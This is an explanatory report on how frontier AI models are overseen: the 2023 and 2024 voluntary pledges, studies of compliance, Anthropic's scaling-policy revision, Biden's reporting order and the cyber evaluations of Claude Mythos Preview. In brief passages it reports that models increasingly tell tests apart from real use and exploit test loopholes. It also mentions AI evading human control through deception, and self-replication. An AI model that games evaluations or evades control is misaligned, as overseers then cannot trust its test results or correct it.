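# Mandatory or voluntary oversight of frontier AI models, and whether intelligence agencies should take part

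## The questions in dispute and the bodies involved

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. One such model can write software, answer scientific questions and operate a computer, whereas older AI systems each did a single job. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the leading American models, and Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI compete with them. Governments that oversee these models want to know what they can do, to be told of accidents and sometimes to delay a release. Since 2023, governments, companies and legislators have disagreed about whether a developer may refuse an outside examination of its models and about which body should examine them.

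Which models count as "frontier" changes as the technology advances, so a frontier model of 2024 is an ordinary one by 2026. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper whose contributors came from universities, think tanks and AI companies, defines a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that could have abilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. The paper uses "could" because many of the precautions it proposes apply before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. It suggests the amount of computing power used in training as a first filter, but acknowledges that its definition is too imprecise for a regulation.

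### Why governments want an early look

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries, separates misuse, in which people cause harm with a model, from malfunctions, in which a model's failure causes harm. Criminals and groups linked to states already use AI in their hacking operations. In 2025 several developers also added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon. Malfunctions range from invented facts and faulty code to loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. The review judged in February 2026 that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, though they were improving in relevant ones such as working unsupervised.

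Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons why a government would want to see a model before release rather than after. First, dangerous abilities can appear without warning during training, and the developer may not notice them. Second, once a model is in wide use, its developer struggles to prevent every misuse. Third, models spread through theft, imitation or deliberate publication. Spread matters most with open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download and run, because the developer cannot recall them.

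National security officials worry about being surprised. A government that learns of a new hacking ability on the day of release learns of it no sooner than its adversaries do. An early look could give the government only a short head start. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open-weight and closed models on hacking tasks and found that two Chinese open-weight models matched closed models released only four and five months before them. The gap had been six to ten months in the institute's 2025 evaluations.

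Early access to a model also provides limited information. Bengio and colleagues found that pre-release test results do not reliably predict what a model will do in use, and that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real work and to exploit loopholes in the tests.

### How much compulsion

Oversight can range from voluntary promises by companies to mandatory government approval. The table lists the main forms from loosest to strictest.

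| Step | What the developer does | What it risks by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge | Promises in public to test its models and manage their risks | Criticism, and a worse standing with officials |
| Contract | Agrees to give a government body access to its models | The loss of the arrangement, but no legal penalty |
| Published framework | Publishes its rules on which capabilities trigger which safeguards | Criticism, or a penalty where a law requires publication |
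| Compulsory report | Tells the government about its tests or about accidents | A fine or other legal action |
| Compulsory test | Submits the model to outside examiners | A fine, or an order to keep the model off the market |
| Licence | Waits for a government body's approval | The right to release the model at all |

Under the loosest arrangements, developers mostly check themselves. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity (2026)*, a study of AI governance arrangements, identifies self-reporting, without outside verification, as the only means of holding companies to the pledges they made at the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Under a contract, an outside body also examines the models. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI joined Anthropic and OpenAI in agreements that let the US Commerce Department evaluate models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps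 up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

Published frameworks usually commit the developer to tightening security and monitoring use if tests show that a model could give a novice real help with a weapon. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated such documents in 2025, and noted that no standardised outside audit checks whether companies follow them.

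Substantial legal compulsion begins with a duty to report, which gives a government information without necessarily giving it a say over the model. California's SB 53, a state law on frontier AI, requires developers to report serious incidents but, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out, gives the state no authority over release.

The biggest change comes between the last two steps. A regulator that enforces a testing rule normally acts after a company has broken it, with a fine, a public reprimand or, in bad cases, exclusion from the market. Under a licence, the company must satisfy the regulator first. Anderljung and colleagues compared this with the permission that governments require for air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. They would have reserved licences for the highest-risk AI activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale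 harm and other methods look inadequate. They also discussed licences for development, because a licence for release might come too late if thieves steal a model or the company uses it internally before then.

In the United States, the stricter federal measures have mostly remained proposals. Congress had enacted no law giving the government broad authority over AI development or use when the Congressional Research Service published *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* in June 2025.

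The scale describes legal duties, but a developer may have less freedom in practice. A company may agree to a request it could lawfully refuse, because it fears what else the government might do. Critics call such a system de facto licensing. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes this charge about the events of summer 2026.

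### Which body does the work

A rule that only requires models to be tested does not specify who must test them. Anderljung and colleagues called the choice of agency to supervise developers very important, but declined to say which new or existing agency it should be. The candidates normally do different work. A standards body develops methods of measurement and seldom penalizes anyone. An intelligence agency collects secrets and knows how foreign states attack computer networks. A finance ministry looks after public money and the stability of banks and markets. A private auditor checks a company against agreed criteria, usually for a fee. A new regulator would have whatever powers the legislature gave it.

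Six American bodies recur in the dispute. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), founded as the AI Safety Institute, is the Commerce Department's model-testing body. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is responsible for voluntary agreements with developers and for unclassified evaluations of model abilities that could endanger national security, chiefly in hacking, biology and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models and coordinates with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The page's title is the centre's new name, but most of the dispute took place while it was called CAISI.

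The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications, breaks codes and hacks foreign networks. It also defends the government's national security networks. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the NSA, the CIA and the other US intelligence agencies.

The National Cyber Director, a White House official, coordinates cybersecurity policy across the government. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency in the Department of Homeland Security, defends federal civilian networks and helps operators of power grids, hospitals and other infrastructure protect theirs. The Treasury, the American finance ministry, collects taxes, manages the national debt, enforces economic sanctions and monitors the stability of the financial system.

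### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it had decided not to release to the public. The model's skill at programming had made it exceptionally good at hacking. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and allowed an attacker to crash a machine by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

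Project Glasswing was Anthropic's plan to give defenders access to the model first. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, received access to find and repair flaws in their own systems. So did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In October 2026 it widened access by moving the members into a larger programme, through which qualifying security professionals can apply to use its most capable models, including a later Mythos model.

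Anthropic was describing its own product, so the outside tests are particularly important. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level exercises, in which a model must break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. No model had completed any exercise at that level before April 2025. The institute also ran a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. It failed to finish a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment.

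A later version of the model did better, completing the company-network attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed the company-network attack, in three of ten attempts. But the simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

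In June, the research organisation Epoch AI gathered the public evidence and separated two skills that the announcement had blurred, finding a flaw and building an exploit (a working method of attack that uses the flaw). Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit-building, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

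The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Glasswing had also sharply increased spending on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI judged that the model's practical advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and ranked flaws better by severity. It concluded overall that the model's abilities were more than hype.

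In Washington the announcement reopened a question the Trump administration had treated as closed. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* reports that within a month the National Cyber Director's office had met technology companies and trade groups, and was discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of models used by federal, state and local governments. It also quotes a source who said the plan predated Mythos. Economic and technology advisers feared delays to new models, while security officials feared a major AI-enabled attack. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the White House was studying an order under which future models would reach the public only after they had been "proven safe — just like an FDA drug", as Goldman reported in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (2026).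 The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve new medicines before companies can sell them.

The main events, before and after Mythos, are these:

- July 2023 and May 2024: AI companies make safety pledges at the White House and in Seoul.
- October 2023: President Biden orders developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. President Trump revokes the order in January 2025.
- November 2023: Britain founds the body now called the AI Security Institute.
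- From 2024: Laws in the European Union, California and New York place duties on frontier developers.
- Spring 2026: Officials in Washington dispute whether intelligence agencies should test models.
- 2 June 2026: President Trump signs an order calling for a voluntary testing framework, whose text the administration later keeps secret.
- 12 June 2026: The Commerce Department's export controls force Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models. Two weeks later OpenAI limits the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.
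- During 2026: The Treasury takes on a role in AI oversight.
- September 2026: AI companies sign a White House accord that provides for outside auditors.
- By December 2026: Members of Congress have proposed mandatory testing and government approval of releases.

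## The company pledges of 2023 and 2024

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made voluntary commitments on safety, security and trust, according to *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

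The companies made eight commitments. They would red-team new models, with testers imitating attackers and other misusers to find weaknesses, and share information about dangerous capabilities with governments and one another. They would protect the weights (internal parameters) of unreleased models from thieves and dishonest staff, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They would also mark AI-generated sound and images so that people could recognise them, publish reports on what their models could and could not do, study harms to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

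The July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so GPT-4 and Claude 2 fell outside it. In September the White House changed this to cover models more powerful than the company's own best, so the pledges could also apply to new models from companies behind the frontier.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that the White House set up no way to monitor the companies or to tell the public what they had done. There was also no penalty for breaking a promise. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* defines accountability as requiring a body that can observe conduct, demand a justification and impose consequences, and the commitments created no such body.

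### Seoul and the if-then commitment

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of an international AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced a second set of pledges, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists 16 signatories, including most of the large American developers, Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, Zhipu AI from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Later additions brought the number to 20.

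Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. According to AGORA's archive copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks become intolerable, explain which safeguards would keep the risks below them, and describe what the company would do if a model crossed one. If no safeguard was enough, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Governments could advise on the thresholds, but the company would choose them and judge whether a model had crossed one. It could change its approach if it publicly explained why.

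These pledges centre on if-then commitments, which require certain safeguards if a model has a certain dangerous capability. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) credits the general formulation to Holden Karnofsky, who later led a revision of Anthropic's framework. Karnofsky argued that people who disagree about whether a danger is close can still agree on what to do if it arrives.

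Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives one example. The "if" is a model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The "then" is a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These include classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content), rewards for people who find ways around the classifiers, and stronger defences against theft of the model's weights. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached the threshold, so it switched on ASL-3 as a precaution.

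### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues published the first comprehensive study of compliance in August 2025. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the wording of the White House text. Red-teaming, for instance, has one indicator for internal tests, one for tests by outsiders and one for whether the tests cover all the risks the text lists. They used only evidence that the companies had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

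The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple came last with 13%, and the other nine scored between 37% and 53%. Scores differed even more between commitments:

| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% | Eight of the 16 companies made no such models and passed automatically |
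| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 reported capabilities, but only five reported safety evaluations |
| Research on harms to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Information sharing | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every listed risk |
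| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | The abstract and the results section give different averages; at least ten companies scored zero |

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, so a low score does not prove that the company broke any. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company with good security has reasons to keep the details private. Some points were also easy to earn. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material.

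A high score also doesn't prove that the pledge changed anything. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's existing business better. Another law firm's article, WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), had observed that many AI companies already practised red-teaming. The study cannot measure the pledge's effect without knowing what companies would have done anyway. It does show that, more than a year later, the public could not tell whether companies had kept most of the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise wording, commitments tailored to each kind of company, and public progress reports, for example after six months.

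### What the Seoul signatories published

Twelve of the 20 Seoul signatories had published a safety framework by December 2025, about ten months after the deadline. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index kept by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists six that had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Zhang and colleagues count both among the eight that failed to honour the commitment.

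Other pledges of the period also went partly unfulfilled. At Britain's Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to let their models be tested before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that three of them had not yet given the British institute pre-release access in late April 2024. In China, 17 companies promised in December 2024 to assess the safety of their models before release. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations.

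Publishing a framework satisfied the Seoul pledge, but the frameworks commit companies to little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers acknowledge that this is a demanding standard for a young field. But a company that matched the best existing framework on each criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall was avoidable.

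The vague wording is a bigger problem, because an if-then commitment needs a measurable condition and a response settled in advance. Stelling and colleagues found that many thresholds rest on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition attached. Most of the companies wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as a pause, or would take them "as appropriate", and it is often unclear who makes the final decision. Seven of the twelve frameworks made no provision for internal audit. Several companies also measure a model's risk relative to what competitors have already released, which could let standards slip across the industry. The review assessed only the documents, so a company may be more or less careful in practice than its framework suggests.

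### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic had published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. *Silent Revision* (2026) reproduces the original wording, in which the company pledged to pause scaling its models or delay releasing them whenever its ability to build them outstripped its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge.

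The company's main reason was that the danger depends on every developer, not just Anthropic. It argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Futurism reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down on its own without regulation.

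Anthropic (2026) also said that the thresholds had proved harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The company added that governments had acted slowly and that no single company could achieve some of the planned safeguards, such as security against the most capable state hackers, which a report from the research institute RAND described as "currently not possible".

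Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. ASL-3 stays in the first category, but stronger measures, such as security against theft by most states' hackers, have moved to the second. Anthropic also promised a risk report every three to six months and a public list of safety goals on which it grades its own progress. It would still delay a highly capable model if it had a clear lead over all competitors, or if every competitor with such a model had strong protections and Anthropic's fell short.

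How much this changed in practice is disputed. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that from its second version the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky makes a similar point, but concedes that readers could easily have taken the policy for a binding promise. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could weaken, and now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen only if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

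Zhang and colleagues came to support the revision on balance, because they prefer an honest account of a company's limits to a promise it will not keep. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They also note that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, since the admission would trigger expensive safeguards or a halt. But they worry that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and they object that Anthropic still largely evaluates itself. They quote METR's policy director, who feared a "frog-boiling effect", in which risk rises gradually and never crosses a line that forces a decision.

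The policy has no enforcer, and Anthropic can change it with only the approval of its board, which consults a trust that the company set up. *Silent Revision* notes that version 3.0 also removed a commitment on deleting model weights, a change the announcement did not specifically mention. Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026.

### Why competition might wear promises down

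Anthropic's reasoning has the structure of a well-known problem in game theory, the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that companies A and B have each promised to pause at a dangerous threshold, and both have now reached it. The market is worth 10 units. If the companies move at the same pace, they get 5 each. If one pauses and the other continues, the one that continues gets 9 and the other gets 1. Each company that continues also adds to the risk of a disaster, at an average cost of 2 units to A and 2 to B. The numbers are invented, but they give these results:

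| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −1, B gets 7 |
| **A continues** | A gets 7, B gets −1 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A does better by continuing whether B pauses (7 rather than 5) or continues (1 rather than −1). B faces the same choice, so both continue and get 1 each, although they would have got 5 each by keeping their promises. A company gains by continuing because it wins 4 more units of the market and loses only 2 to added risk. It does not count the harm to its rival, and the table leaves out the harm to everyone else.

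A penalty for continuing can change the result if it is larger than what a company gains by continuing, which here is 2. With a fine of 3, A would get 4 by continuing and 5 by pausing when B pauses, and −2 by continuing and −1 by pausing when B continues, so it would do better to pause in both cases. Damage to a company's reputation works the same way, but only if outsiders notice the broken promise and care enough about it. A promise to pause if the other company does could also work, if each can see what the other is doing. Anthropic's two remaining commitments to delay are conditional in this way, and the company admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions hold.

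*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) develops the idea into a fuller mathematical model, in which labs compete for a commercial prize and a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. In the model, the risk of catastrophe is 75.0% when the labs race and 4.1% when they coordinate. If the labs race but each must devote a quarter of its effort to safety, the risk falls only to 53.6%. These percentages depend on the values chosen for the model and are not forecasts. The comparison suggests that extra safety work is a poor substitute for agreement on speed, and the paper concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed achieves little unless it binds every lab.

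The Responsible Scaling Policy revision is the best evidence for this argument, because the company gave competition as its reason. But the evidence comes from one company and concerns a situation it expected, in which one developer pauses while others press ahead. Anthropic wrote that this had "not yet arisen". It had meanwhile put ASL-3 in place on its own, at what it called reasonable cost. Its record suggests that a promise can survive competition while it is easy to keep, but is in danger once keeping it might mean falling behind. The clauses that measure risk against competitors' models fit the same explanation. The eight missing frameworks are weaker support, since neglect could explain them equally well.

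### The case for pledges

Defenders of voluntary commitments answer that governments can obtain them quickly and companies can correct them as knowledge grows. The White House secured its first seven signatories when Congress had passed no comparable law. Companies from China, the Emirates and Europe signed the Seoul pledges, though no single legislature governs them all. Pledges can also outlast binding rules. President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI, but Wang and colleagues note that nobody cancelled the White House commitments.

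Anthropic's early revisions show how a company can correct its own policy. Its first policy required a full round of testing every three months. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months because the schedule had pushed staff to test often instead of testing well. It also stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, which could miss new risks. If the original schedule had been in a statute, legislators would have had to amend it.

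The same freedom lets a company relax a standard when convenient. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the security part of that standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the threats in question did not require such protection. It may be right, but no outside body had to agree. Stelling and colleagues found that some frameworks had grown weaker without clear justification. They add that outsiders cannot easily tell whether a change is sensible or weakens the framework if the company publishes no log of its changes.

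The strongest evidence for pledges is that other companies and legislators copied them. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar ones, and rules in the European Union, California and New York now call for safety frameworks. Karnofsky had argued that voluntary adoption could serve as a prototype for regulation. But a law that only requires a company to follow its own framework is as vague as the framework the company chose to write. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul pledges in the official announcement, but added that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them.

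## Compulsory reporting under the 2023 US executive order

On 30 October 2023, three months after the first White House pledges, President Biden turned part of what the companies had promised into a legal duty. His *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from the developers of the most powerful models. An executive order instructs federal agencies and can't create new powers over private companies, so Biden used powers he already had under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress passed to prepare American industry for war.

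The Defense Production Act has three main parts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Title I lets the president make companies accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies for industries that matter to defence. Title VII contains general provisions, including a power to demand information from companies, for example to study whether American industry can support national defence. Biden used only this last power to impose the reporting duty.

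### What developers had to report

The order covered "dual-use foundation models". It defined these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that are good, or could easily be modified to be good, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its three examples were making it much easier for non-experts to produce weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful hacking, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse.

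Before training a model, a developer can't know for certain what it will be able to do. The order therefore set numerical thresholds that would apply until the Commerce Department chose its own.

| What triggered the duty | Threshold | What the owner or developer reported |
|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | Training plans, security measures, who held the weights, and test results |
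| A model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | More than 10²³ operations in training | The same |
| A computing cluster in one data centre, with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second | A theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second | Its existence, location and total computing power |

The test results came from red-teaming. Until NIST published guidance on how to test, a company had to report results only if it had run tests on any of four dangers: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy or spread itself.

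The duty on clusters applied to anyone who acquired, built or owned one, including individuals and companies that trained no models. It let the government know where someone could train a very large model. Under a separate law on economic emergencies, the order also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

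### What the thresholds measure

An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. The number of operations needed to train a model depends mainly on the model's size and the amount of training data. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, then multiply by six. About two of the six operations per parameter per token are used to compute the model's prediction, and four to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards.

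Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take an estimated 6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the threshold. Training the same model on 17 trillion tokens would exceed it.

The threshold for models is a total number of operations, while the threshold for clusters is a number of operations per second. At full theoretical speed, a cluster at its threshold could reach the model threshold of 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. At 40% of that speed, it would need about a month.

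### From the first survey to the revocation

On 26 January 2024, two days before its deadline, the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, discussed the plan at Stanford University the same day. The WIRED article *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government* (2024) reported that she did not say what the government might do with the information. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported that companies had agreed on the categories of danger to test for, but that no common standard governed the tests. Officials therefore could not be sure that companies' results were comparable.

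By October 2024, companies had reported test results, training plans and large computing clusters, according to the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024).

The survey covered only one point in time, so in September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring regular reports (Federal Register, 2024). Every three months, a company would have to notify the department of any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those it planned for the next six months. The department would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop. The proposal also raised the connection speed that defined a cluster to 300 gigabits per second and left biological models to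 a separate survey.

The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that reporting would take them a combined 5,000 hours a year. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time.

The rule was still a proposal in mid-November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Donald Trump had promised during his campaign to repeal Biden's order, which he called dangerous and a hindrance to innovation. He revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through an order that the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* identifies as Executive Order 14148. The Commerce Department had not completed its rule when Biden's order was revoked, less than 15 months after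 he issued it.

### The case for reporting

Supporters saw reporting as the lightest mandate that would still be useful. A government that doesn't know which models companies are building can't judge whether those models are dangerous or whether it needs stronger rules. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, told WIRED that it seemed reasonable for the government to know what AI companies were doing when their chief executives were predicting superintelligence within a few years. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, called the reports an important step but said that "much more is needed".

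The duty was light in that a company could train and release any model as long as it reported. But it went further than the pledges, because companies now had to share information with the government, and had to tell it about a model while it was still being planned, months before anyone could test it.

The reporting duty set no safety standard for companies to meet, and it gave the Commerce Department no power to delay a model whose test results looked alarming. Officials sometimes described the duty as if it did more. Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, told Boak that the government wanted to know that systems were safe before their release and that "companies need to meet that bar".

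The government also depended on the companies' own tests. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that disclosure works well for simple systems, which outsiders can understand once the owner reveals how they work, but not for frontier models that can recognise a test. It argues that even full access to a model's weights and training records does not solve this problem. This weakens the case for relying on reported test results, but matters less for reports on training plans and computing clusters, which describe what a company intends and owns.

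### Whether the law allowed it

Critics objected that Biden had stretched a defence law to regulate a civilian technology. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, noted that the Act dates from the Cold War and exists to ensure the nation's defence, while wider worries about discrimination and lost jobs had helped motivate the order. The complaint also covers other uses of the Act. *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow's (2026) essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes it as a general-purpose tool that presidents of both parties have used to intervene in the economy.

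The reporting duty was narrower than the order as a whole and rested on the Defense Production Act, which the Commerce Department already used to survey important industries. The department argued that makers of military aircraft, surveillance equipment and security software increasingly relied on AI models, so the government needed to know how many companies could supply such models and how reliable and secure the models were. Questions about biological weapons and self-replication fit less easily into an industrial survey, because they concern what a model might do if misused rather than whether the armed forces can buy a good one. The department justified them by saying that the defence industry had to prepare for enemies who used models with these capabilities.

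No court ruled on the matter before Trump revoked the order, but the worry about precedent proved justified. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported that in February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the same Act to make Anthropic allow military use of its technology on the government's terms. An analysis in Lawfare concluded that the threat probably rested on Title I, which gives the government the power to compel, and called this an enormous escalation from Biden's requests for information. It also found that Biden's order had made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act did not cover AI at all, though this would not make every demand lawful.

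In September 2026, Trump named the Act among the laws that already let the government deal with threats from AI, according to *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026).

### Whether computing power indicates danger

The thresholds drew criticism from the start. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told WIRED that a model could be dangerous without crossing a threshold. Omaar (2024) also objected to them on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*.

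The number of operations measures how much computing went into training a model, not what the model can do. As developers find better training methods, they can produce the same abilities with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold misses a growing number of dangerous models. The Commerce Department's definition of training included later fine-tuning, but not the computing a finished model uses to answer a question, which can also improve its results. The same amount of computing can also mean different levels of danger in different fields, which the order itself allowed for by setting the threshold for biological models a thousand times lower.

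The general threshold was high. WIRED cited a congressional report that put it slightly above the computing used for GPT-4, and in September 2024 the Commerce Department acknowledged that it was higher than the computing used for all or virtually all models in use. The reporting requirement therefore applied mostly to the next generation of models. This suited a government that wanted early warning, but it left out the models people were already using and misusing.

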